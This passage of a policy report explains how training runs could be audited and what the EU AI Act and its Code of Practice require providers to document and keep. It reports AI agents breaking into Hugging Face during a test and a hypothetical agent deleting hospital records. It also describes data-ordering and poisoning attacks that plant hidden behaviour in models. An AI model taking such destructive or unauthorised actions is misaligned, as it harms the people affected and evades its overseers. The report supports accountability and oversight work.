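Nadkarni and colleagues applied the same idea to facts. They found facts that OLMo 2 had just learned, such as which city is the capital of a country, and searched the preceding stretch of data for documents that mention both the country and the city. Then they replaced those documents, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the stretch, and trained again. Accuracy on these facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. The learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

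The obvious documents were therefore only part of the cause, which a search of the dataset could not have shown. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version of this experiment five times because even unchanged re-runs gave different results. An auditor would have to do the same to tell a small effect from noise.

The re-run also needs the data exactly as it was. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) reports that a "removed" marker has replaced some of the PDF documents in the public reproduction dataset since the training of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. There may be good reasons for such a deletion, but it hinders an exact re-run.

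### How much the data order matters

Data order seems to have very little effect on a model's average performance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five copies of a 300-million-weight model that differed only in the order of the data. The standard deviation of their losses was 0.0072, about the same as the 0.0076 from varying only the initial weights. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training order had little effect on whether the model memorised it.

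*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs of small Pythia models, changing the initial weights and the data order together. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but agreement between runs on individual questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs of the largest model, with 410 million weights, went wrong and ended with unusually low scores.

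*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two factors in a model with 160 million weights. The broad pattern of which data helped at which stage stayed the same when either factor changed, though data order may have caused slightly more variation. The analysis leaves out one run because the public release lacks the record of its data order.

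The order in which a model is fine-tuned on whole datasets can affect its safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), an 8-billion-weight Llama model was fine-tuned on four datasets in turn. With an ordinary baseline method, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 7.8% of the time after one order and 15.5% after another. Chance may explain part of this gap. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the random seed changed.

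A deliberately chosen order of training examples can have far larger effects. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker who controls only the order can stop a model from learning or plant a hidden behaviour in it. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports 99.5% accuracy on a toy arithmetic task when the examples were repeated in a fixed order and 0.30% when they were reshuffled on every pass. Ordinary pre-training is unlikely to show effects this extreme, but an auditor who inspects only the contents of a dataset could not detect that its order had been manipulated.

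### What the finished model can show by itself

Auditors can answer many questions without any of these records. They can test the model that people will use to find out whether it gives dangerous help, how often it deceives users and how easily people can get around its refusals. A history of the training run would add little to a decision about releasing the model. Developers can sometimes fix a problem without knowing when it began. Schreiber and Goldstein detected misalignment in the finished GPT-4o, then removed about three quarters of it by repeating the fine-tuning at a much lower learning rate, while keeping 98% of the performance on the coding task.

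The finished weights also hold some information about the order in which the model saw its training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time on names it had not seen before. If this worked for pre-training data, an auditor might recover part of the data order without records from the developer.

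So far the method has limits. The classifier needs examples whose place in the training order is already known, and it did worse on sets that were next to each other in the sequence. After the model was trained for 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier also responds mainly to recent training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an early set again, that set looked like the newest, so an auditor could get the wrong answer about when the model first saw a document.

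Liu and colleagues found that models learn skills in a regular order, which gives auditors another shortcut. If most models learn to copy before they learn arithmetic, an auditor can assume that a new model did too. This works for common skills but is of little use for something like emergent misalignment, which appeared in some models and not others, and at different steps in two runs of the same model.

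Tests of a finished model are least useful for finding the cause of a behaviour or identifying something that later training has covered up. They can show that a model is misaligned, but not which documents made it so or whether stopping training earlier would have prevented it. Investigators need the training records after an incident, as do developers who want to avoid the same mistake in their next model.

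Those records are useful only if they fit together, so that each checkpoint leads to the right data and settings. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a tamper-evident ledger that links released checkpoints to dataset versions, training configurations and evaluation results. The different uses need the following:

- To test what the model does now: the final weights.
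- To date a behaviour: checkpoints from every stage and branch of training, the step and token count of each, and the learning-rate schedule.
- To narrow the date afterwards: the full training state at the start of the gap, the data and its order, and the run configuration.
- To estimate the influence of training examples with TracInCP: checkpoints, the learning rates, and the examples themselves. The step-by-step version also needs the data order and the weights at each step that used the example.
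- To test a suspected cause by re-running: the full training state from before the behaviour appeared, an unaltered copy of the data, its order, and the run configuration.

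## What must every provider document about training, data and compute?

Providers have to write down how they trained the model, on what data, and with how much computation and energy. The duty comes from Article 53(1)(a), and Section 1 of *Annex XI* sets the minimum content. Four of its entries concern training:

- Point 2(b) covers the design of the model and the training process: methods and techniques, key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the developers optimised the model for, and the relevance of the different parameters.
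- Point 2(c) covers the data for training, testing and validation: its type, provenance, curation, amount, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and biases.
- Point 2(d) covers the computational resources, the training time and "other relevant details related to the training".
- Point 2(e) covers the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

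The remaining entries describe the model itself, including its intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. Article 53(1)(a) also mentions the results of the model's evaluation, but Section 1 has no entry for them. The detailed rules on evaluations are in Section 2, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

Annex XI is loose enough that a provider could cite the same wording whether it described its curation methods in one sentence or in fifty pages. The Model Documentation Form in Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* is more specific. Oliver and Bommasani were the chair and vice-chair of the working group that produced the chapter. Signatories commit to having documented at least everything in the form when they place a model on the market, though they may use their own format.

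The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that its documentation is adequate. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that providers outside the Code compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences, so the form is relevant to them too.

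These are the form's items on training, data, compute and energy:

| Item | Detail | Recommended length | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Main stages, methods, key design choices, assumptions, what the developers optimised for | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the provider made the key design choices | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
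| Data type | Tick boxes: text, images, audio, video, other | None | AI Office, national authorities, downstream firms |
| Data provenance | Tick boxes for six kinds of source, plus "other" | None | AI Office, national authorities, downstream firms |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Methods, annotation, models used to generate synthetic data, rights to third-party data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
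| Number of data points | Separate figures for training, testing and validation, with the unit | None | AI Office (two significant figures), national authorities (one) |
| Scope and main characteristics | Subject areas, geography, languages, modalities | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data curation | Cleaning, normalisation, augmentation | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream firms |
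| Unsuitable sources | Methods for detecting them, if any | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Identifiable biases | Methods for addressing them, if any | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Training time | Wall-clock days and hardware days, or a range of months | None | AI Office (days, one significant figure), national authorities (range) |
| Training computation | Number of operations | None | AI Office (two significant figures), national authorities (order of magnitude) |
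| Method for computation | How the provider measured or estimated it | None | AI Office, national authorities |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, two significant figures | None | AI Office, national authorities |
| Method for energy | How the provider measured or estimated it | 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Computation in use | Operations for a benchmark task, two significant figures, with the task and hardware | None | AI Office, national authorities |

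The recommended lengths for the seven descriptions of training and data add up to 2,000 words. Those for the whole form, including the product items, add up to about 3,000, though a provider can write more.

### The training process

Oliver and Bommasani include an example, about 80 words long, of how a provider might describe its training. The imaginary provider starts from random weights, uses "gradient-based optimization via the Adam optimizer", makes one pass over "a large pretraining corpus", and then makes ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. The example gives no learning rate, batch size or count of training steps. It is a fifth of the recommended length, so a real answer would presumably be fuller, but the item doesn't expressly require such settings.

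Annex XI and the form both include the relevance of the different parameters "as applicable", and neither defines "parameters". Elsewhere in Annex XI the word means the model's weights, but nobody could explain the relevance of billions of weights one by one. If it means settings here, such as the learning rate, a provider would have to discuss at least the settings that mattered.

The documentation has to cover later development as well as pre-training. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and that all later development by the same provider belongs to the same model. A provider that fine-tunes its model again after release therefore has to update the existing documentation. The smaller experimental runs that often precede the large run are not part of this lifecycle.

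### The data

For provenance, the provider ticks the kinds of source it used: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, and data collected through other means. In a longer description, the provider explains how it obtained and selected the data and what resources it used to annotate the data. For third-party data, it also explains how it acquired the rights, unless the public summary already covers this.

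The provider chooses a unit for counting the data, such as tokens, documents, images or hours of video, and has to define it. The form separates training data from testing and validation data, but it doesn't break down the training data by stage. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and post-trains it on 10 billion. To two significant figures, the total is 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens with or without the post-training data. The AI Office would learn the amount of post-training data only if the provider chose to mention it in one of the descriptions.

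Under curation, the provider describes in general terms how it turned raw material into training data. The form's examples are filtering out advertisements, splitting text into tokens, and back-translation (translating text into another language and back to create new versions).

The item on unsuitable sources has the same recommended length as the description of the entire training process. It covers illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images published without consent, and personal data that the provider would be processing unlawfully. Because this item and the item on bias both include the words "if any", a provider that ran no such checks can complete them truthfully by saying so, although it may then have problems under other laws.

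### Compute and energy

Suppose a provider trains a model for 80 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that on average. The European Commission's hardware-based formula multiplies the number of chips N, the time in seconds L, the peak speed H and the utilisation U:

C = N × L × H × U = 10⁴ × 6.9 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations

In the version for the AI Office, the provider reports 8 × 10¹ wall-clock days, 8 × 10⁵ hardware days, the type of chip, and 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In the version for national authorities, it reports a training time of one to three months and computation on the order of 10²⁵ operations. In both, it must explain which period the training time covers.

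The provider can also estimate the number of operations from the model's architecture. For many language models, this is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as the provider documents its assumptions and the uncertainty. With that margin, a reported 2.8 × 10²⁵ could mean a true value anywhere from about 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵, so the second significant figure is not very informative.

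The total also depends on what the provider counts. For most general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to changing the weights. To establish whether a model has systemic risk, the provider has to count more, including the generation of synthetic training data that isn't public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. It may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to train this one (distillation), so two models with similar abilities can have very different totals.

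The Commission wrote these counting rules for the legal thresholds. In the form, providers describe whatever method they used, unless the Commission has set one. Article 53(5) allows it to do so by delegated act, to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable".

Providers can estimate training energy from the computation if they don't have a direct measurement. If they can't make an estimate because a cloud or hardware company withholds information, they may enter "N/A" and specify what is missing. The energy a model consumes after release depends on the hardware and on how people use the model, so providers instead report the computation for a set task, such as generating 100,000 tokens.

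The form has no field for the "other relevant details related to the training" in Annex XI. Neither text explains which details those are.

### Identifying the model

The form includes an item on model authenticity so that readers can tell which model the documentation describes. The provider supplies evidence of the model's origin and identity "where available". If the provider distributes the model as files, this evidence can be a hash of them. Anyone with the files and the documented hash can check that the documentation belongs to that exact version. If customers can use the model only over the internet, the provider can give the web address of the service instead, but an address doesn't identify a particular set of weights as a hash does. Only the AI Office and national authorities may see this evidence.

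The provider also gives its legal name, the model's name and versions, the dates of the model's first release and its EU release, and any earlier general-purpose model it built this one from. The documentation has a version number and the date of its last update.

The product items cover the following:

- Design: the architecture (20 words), the key design specifications of the model (100 words), and the types and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs. The AI Office gets the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream firms get one of eight ranges.
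- Distribution: the channels through which people can get the model, the level of access each one gives, and the licence. The provider also lists any training data, training code or evaluation code that it makes available.
- Use: the acceptable use policy, the intended or prohibited uses (200 words), and the kinds of AI system into which other firms can or shouldn't integrate the model (up to 300 words).
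- Integration: the technical means, hardware and software that downstream firms need (100 words each).

### How far the minimum goes

Article 53(1)(a) requires the content of Annex XI "at a minimum", so a provider that has filled in every point may still have to provide more if its documentation fails to describe the training process. But Annex XI also says that providers must supply the information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small company with a modest text model can therefore argue for a shorter account than a company at the frontier, and the Commission can use the same words to demand more detail about a powerful model.

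Neither Annex XI nor the form contains a scale for applying this. Signatories document the same items for a model just above 10²³ operations as for one a thousand times larger, though they can adjust the depth of their answers. Providers outside the Code have to judge what is appropriate until the Commission or a court decides a case.

### Who sees the documentation

The AI Office may request only the documentation that is strictly necessary for its tasks at that time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. They would typically do so when a high-risk AI system they are checking, such as one that screens job applicants, is built on another company's model. Anyone who receives the information must keep trade secrets confidential and protect the material against cyberattack.

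Firms that build on the model receive their documentation without asking, but it is much less detailed. Annex XII sets the minimum, which covers the type and provenance of the data and the curation methods, but not the training process, compute or energy. The firms can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Signatories normally have to answer within 14 days.

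Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation, but don't require it. Signatories must check the documentation's quality, protect it from unintended changes, and keep earlier versions for a set period.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted their documentation already.

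### Open-source models

The exemption for open-source models without systemic risk covers all of this documentation. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The Commission accepts restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

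The provider also can't charge for the model. The exemption doesn't apply if people can use the model only on the provider's own paid website, or on a free one that shows paid advertising. The provider can still sell optional support.

None of these conditions concerns training, so a provider can qualify without disclosing how many tokens or operations it used. The usage information it must publish covers inputs, outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means of integration. The Act's recitals justify the exemption on the grounds that open models are transparent, and anyone can examine the finished weights. But the Commission acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

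### Modified models

A firm that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model can add its changes, including any new training data, to the original documentation if it has a copy. In the form, it names the model it modified.

To apply the one-third test, the firm needs to know the original model's training compute, but the original provider gives that number only to the authorities. If the firm can neither find nor estimate it, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. In July 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit, though it thought more might do so later.

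### The public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) separately requires every provider, open-source or not, to publish a summary of the content used for training, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), whereas the Model Documentation Form is voluntary.

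The summary has to cover the data from every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, but it requires much less precise amounts than the form does. For text, the provider chooses among less than a billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion, so the middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The provider doesn't have to disclose how much of the total came from each source.

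About the identity of the sources, the public summary is often more specific than the confidential form:

- Public datasets: the provider names and links every large one. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for its modality. If a provider used ten trillion tokens of public text, it has to name each dataset of more than 300 billion. At most 33 datasets per modality can pass this test, and the provider describes the rest in general terms.
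- Websites: the provider names its crawlers, explains their purpose and behaviour, and gives the months in which they collected data. It lists the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- Private datasets: for data licensed from rights holders, the provider states only that it has such licences and whether the data is text, images, audio or video. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
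- User data: the provider discloses whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
- Synthetic data: the provider names the general-purpose models that generated it if they are on the market, and gives information about any others, including its own unreleased models.
- Other data: the provider describes material such as digitised books and examples labelled by people it hired.

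The summary also gives the date the provider last acquired data, the languages covered, and the measures taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. It doesn't list individual works. A rights holder whose website is missing from the list can ask whether the provider scraped it, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer.

Providers have to publish the summary by the time they release the model in the EU. If they train the model further on data that changes the summary, they have to update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models released before August 2025, they can leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they have to state and justify each gap.

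Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from other providers, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria 3.2, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five against up to 242 criteria. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness.

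The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data contained the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as its legal summary, so it may not have meant it as one.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean the public learns much. Bria's summary scored 87% for transparency, but the company reported training only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

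Seven months later, many developers had still published little or no information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* of 26 August 2026. By then the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its earlier informal questions about copyright.

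## What is added for models with systemic risk?

Providers of models with systemic risk have to add three descriptions to their technical documentation. Section 2 of *Annex XI* lists them:

- Point 1: a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding the model's limitations.
- Point 2: where applicable, a detailed description of the measures for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".
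- Point 3: where applicable, a detailed description of the system architecture, explaining how the software components build on one another.

Only point 2 concerns training directly. It mentions alignment, which is training that makes a model behave as its developers intend and usually takes place in post-training. Section 2 adds no requirements for pre-training. As with Section 1, a provider can satisfy every point with a written account.

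The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter assumed the rules for these models would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned in a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

### How the Code covers Section 2

Measure 10.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) covers Section 2. Signatories commit to drawing up detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems (as far as they know), its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations. The AI Office can request all of these descriptions.

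The list in Measure 10.1 doesn't quite match Annex XI. If a company fine-tunes its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, that is a safety mitigation, so the company has to describe it in detail. Fine-tuning the same model to write better code is a "model adaptation" under point 2 of Annex XI, but Measure 10.1 has no item for it. The company would probably describe it in the Model Documentation Form's short account of the training process. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on code can affect safety too.

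Signatories also have to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation. They don't need to store this information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office requests it.

### The Model Report

Signatories must send the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, without waiting for a request. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

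Most of the report is about risk. The company has to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding them. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five random samples of the test inputs and the model's outputs.

On training, Measure 7.1 requires only a "high-level description" of how the company developed the model, including the training method and data, and how these differ from the method and data used for its other models on the market. This comparison, which is not in the Model Documentation Form, could show a reader of the Model Report that, for example, the new model had much more reinforcement learning than the last one. But Measure 7.1 sets no minimum number of stages, settings or data quantities that the company must mention.

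In the report, the company also describes in general terms which techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months (Measure 7.3). It also reports developments that materially change the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5), which could include a training technique that makes it much easier to spread a run across distant data centres.

If further post-training materially changes what the model can do, the company has to update the report before releasing the new version and explain the changes in a changelog. For its most capable models, it normally has to send an update at least every six months. The AI Office therefore builds up a dated history of the released versions, but this history begins at release, when pre-training is over.

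### Commitments, examples and judgement calls

Several other provisions come closer to the training run itself. They differ in how firmly they bind a signatory:

| Provision | What signatories commit to | What is only an example or a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.2 | Run lighter evaluations at appropriate trigger points throughout the model's lifecycle | Training compute and development stage are examples of triggers |
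| Measure 3.1 | Gather information relevant to each systemic risk | Reviewing training data is an example of a method |
| Appendix 4.4 | Reduce the risk of sabotage to training | Checking training data for tampering is the listed method, which a company may replace |
| Appendix 4.2 | Account for every stored copy of unreleased weights | A registry is the listed method, which a company may replace |
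| Appendix 3.4 | Give evaluation teams adequate access and information | Activations, gradients and relevant training data "as appropriate" |
| Measure 9.2 | Analyse the root cause of serious incidents | The level of detail depends on how severe the incident is |

Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. So if an evaluation can't work without gradients, the company has to provide them, even if this is inconvenient. However, the company is the first to judge what the evaluation needs.

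### Tests while the model is training

Measure 1.2 is the closest the Code comes to requiring observation of a training run in progress. Companies set trigger points for testing, which they describe and justify in their Framework, the document that explains how they manage systemic risks. The tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for the full pre-release evaluation. The model's lifecycle includes pre-training, so a company that tested nothing until post-training would struggle to claim it had tested throughout the lifecycle. But the Code sets no minimum number of tests.

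METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of when a company might choose to test its models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer and doesn't present it as ideal. The developer tests at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms), after each phase of post-training, and at events such as giving the model new tools. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares with the Code, a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning triggered an assessment.

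Triggers based on doubling become sparse as the run goes on. Suppose a run has 100,000 equal steps of 1,000 documents each, and one test falls at step 12,500. The next tests come at steps 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000. Between the last two, the model trains on 50 million documents with no scheduled test. If a behaviour appears in that half of the run, the tests can't narrow down when it appeared, unless another trigger falls in between.

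The tests produce scores and lead to decisions. The detailed description of evaluations under Measure 10.1 covers all evaluations the company carries out under the chapter, which on a natural reading includes the lighter ones. The company also has to keep track of key decisions that result from a test, such as pausing the run, adding a safeguard or continuing as planned. Under Measure 4.2, companies may proceed with development only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable, so a decision to continue can matter as much as a decision to stop.

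None of this requires the company to keep the checkpoint it tested. It can test the model at step 50,000, record the score and delete the weights. An auditor could then read that the model scored 12% on a test of hacking skills, but couldn't repeat the test, try a harder one, or examine how the model had changed internally by the next test.

The strongest counterargument is that the Code requires evaluations under Appendix 3 to be reproducible, and nobody can reproduce a result without the model that produced it. But Measure 1.2 expressly exempts the lighter tests from Appendix 3. Even for the full evaluation, Samwald and colleagues suggest demonstrating reproducibility by giving the AI Office test data, code and documentation of the test environment, and their examples don't include the weights.

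The AI Office may see a company's testing plan before it sees any results. The company must finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold, and give the AI Office access within another five business days. Both steps can happen while the model is still training. The company normally submits the scores with the Model Report at release.

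*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) has a longer list of information that companies could share at these earlier stages, including how they will monitor capabilities and risks during training, the computing cluster's location and capacity, and how many weeks or months outside evaluators will get. The Framework partly covers the monitoring plans, but doesn't have to identify the cluster.

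Outsiders disagree with the Code's drafters about how much the documentation should reveal about such choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers do not have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. That is too strong for signatories, who have to record key decisions and explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, though each company judges which decisions are key. GovAI, a research organisation, similarly finds in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that regulators have little insight into how providers monitor and respond to worrying biological findings before release.

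### Checks for poisoned data

Poisoning means planting examples in the training data that give the model a hidden flaw. Measure 3.1 lists reviewing the data for signs of poisoning as one of eight suggested ways to gather information about a risk, alongside web searches and expert interviews. A company can skip this review if it gathers enough relevant information in other ways.

The security rules in Appendix 4.4 are firmer. A company must reduce the risk of sabotage to training, and the listed method is to check the training data for signs of tampering. A company that uses another method must achieve the same objective and justify the choice in the Model Report.

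Neither provision requires the company to record which files it checked, keep hashes of them, or preserve the data. The company does describe its security measures in the Model Report, so an auditor who later suspects poisoning would know that a check took place but might be unable to repeat it. A check of the files' contents would also miss an attack that changes the order of the training data.

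### The register of stored weights

The registry in Appendix 4.2 lists all devices and locations where the company stores unreleased model weights, which include intermediate checkpoints. A trajectory auditor could use it to find out which checkpoints still exist.

But the registry is meant to protect against theft. It doesn't have to record the training step each copy comes from or a hash of its contents, and it doesn't cover the optimizer's state unless the company stores that with the weights. Nothing in Appendix 4.2 requires the company to keep an entry after deleting the copy. Under the Code, a company's duty to protect the weights ends when it publishes or securely deletes them. Each checkpoint a company keeps also needs access controls and, as appropriate, encryption, which gives the company a reason to keep fewer.

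The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For this comparison, Samwald and colleagues define "model" as a single version. If a checkpoint counts as a version, a company could leave its early checkpoints out of the registry until the run matches the capability of the best open model.

### What evaluators may see

Evaluators get deeper access than the AI Office gets from the documents. Appendix 3.4 applies to the full evaluation, which must take place at least before release. Evaluators receive activations (the model's internal signals as it processes an input) and gradients, as well as relevant training data and past evaluation results as appropriate. Signatories normally must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access on the same terms.

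An evaluator with gradients and the text of training examples could calculate a TracIn score at the final weights. This would be a first step toward tracing a behaviour to its cause, but scores from the last checkpoint alone can mislead. Appendix 3.4 does not mention earlier checkpoints or the data order.

Evaluators also get the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, if one exists. Testing it can help show whether the released model lacks a dangerous skill or has it but refuses to use it, even without a checkpoint from before refusal training, though it doesn't show when the model learned the skill.

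*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company. They could then assess the integrity of training data and the design of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises). The evaluators would need access to the training pipelines and the staff who run them, and Appendix 3.4 doesn't specifically provide for this access. The AI Office has sought experts' views on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

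### After a serious incident

Training can lead to a reportable incident. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a pre-release test to have been reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

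Measure 9.2 requires signatories to investigate the causes of an incident and report a root-cause analysis. The analysis describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's template follows the same list. The analysis must be in the final report, which is due no later than 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. It isn't part of the initial report, which is due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

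Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records. A company could report the instructions the agent received, the commands it issued and the filter that failed to stop them. That analysis would explain how the incident unfolded, but perhaps not why the model was inclined to delete records. The inclination might come from a reinforcement learning task that rewarded the model for freeing up storage space. The contributing factors could extend to such a task, since "including" introduces a minimum in the Code, but Measure 9.2 doesn't mention training data, checkpoints or rewards.

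In the Code's recitals, Samwald and colleagues make a good argument for keeping such records. They point out that by the time a company learns of an incident, it may have lost or overwritten the relevant information, so it needs to start tracking it beforehand. Measure 9.2, however, requires companies to report only "to the best of their knowledge" and to note what they don't yet have. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* likewise interprets the duty as reporting what the provider knows. A company that deleted its intermediate checkpoints before the incident could truthfully report that it can't tell when the model acquired the behaviour.

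## What has to be kept for ten years?

The ten-year rules cover written documentation. No rule for general-purpose models sets a minimum period for keeping the records of the training run itself, so a provider may delete all its intermediate checkpoints before releasing the model.

Article 53, which creates the duty to document, contains no retention period. Providers must keep the documentation up to date and supply it on request, so they presumably have to keep it for as long as the model is on sale. Article 53 alone does not make clear how long they must keep it after that.

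The ten-year requirement comes from Article 54, which applies to providers based outside the EU. Before placing a model on the market, such a provider has to appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate. According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's web page *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the representative verifies that the provider has drawn up the documentation and keeps a copy available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model is placed on the market. The copy covers everything in Annex XI, so for a model with systemic risk it includes the descriptions of evaluations, adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

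The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the other periods, which bind only its signatories. The table's last column applies each rule to a hypothetical model that a provider places on the EU market on 1 March 2026 and withdraws on 1 March 2030.

| Rule | Who keeps the material | Material | Period | End date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 54(3)(b) | EU representative of a non-EU provider | Copy of the Annex XI documentation | 10 years from placing on the market | 1 March 2036 |
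| Measure 1.1 | Signatories of the Transparency Chapter | Previous versions of the Model Documentation | 10 years from placing on the market | 1 March 2036 |
| Measure 10.1 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Descriptions of architecture, integration, evaluations and safety mitigations | At least 10 years from placing on the market | 1 March 2036 or later |
| Measure 9.4 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Documentation of serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | 15 January 2035 or later, for a file dated 15 January 2030 |

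A provider may have to keep incident files longer than the model's documentation. If a customer still runs a copy of the example model in 2032 and that copy causes a serious incident, the provider has to keep the incident file until at least 2037, although it may discard the documentation in March 2036.

### Who falls between the rules

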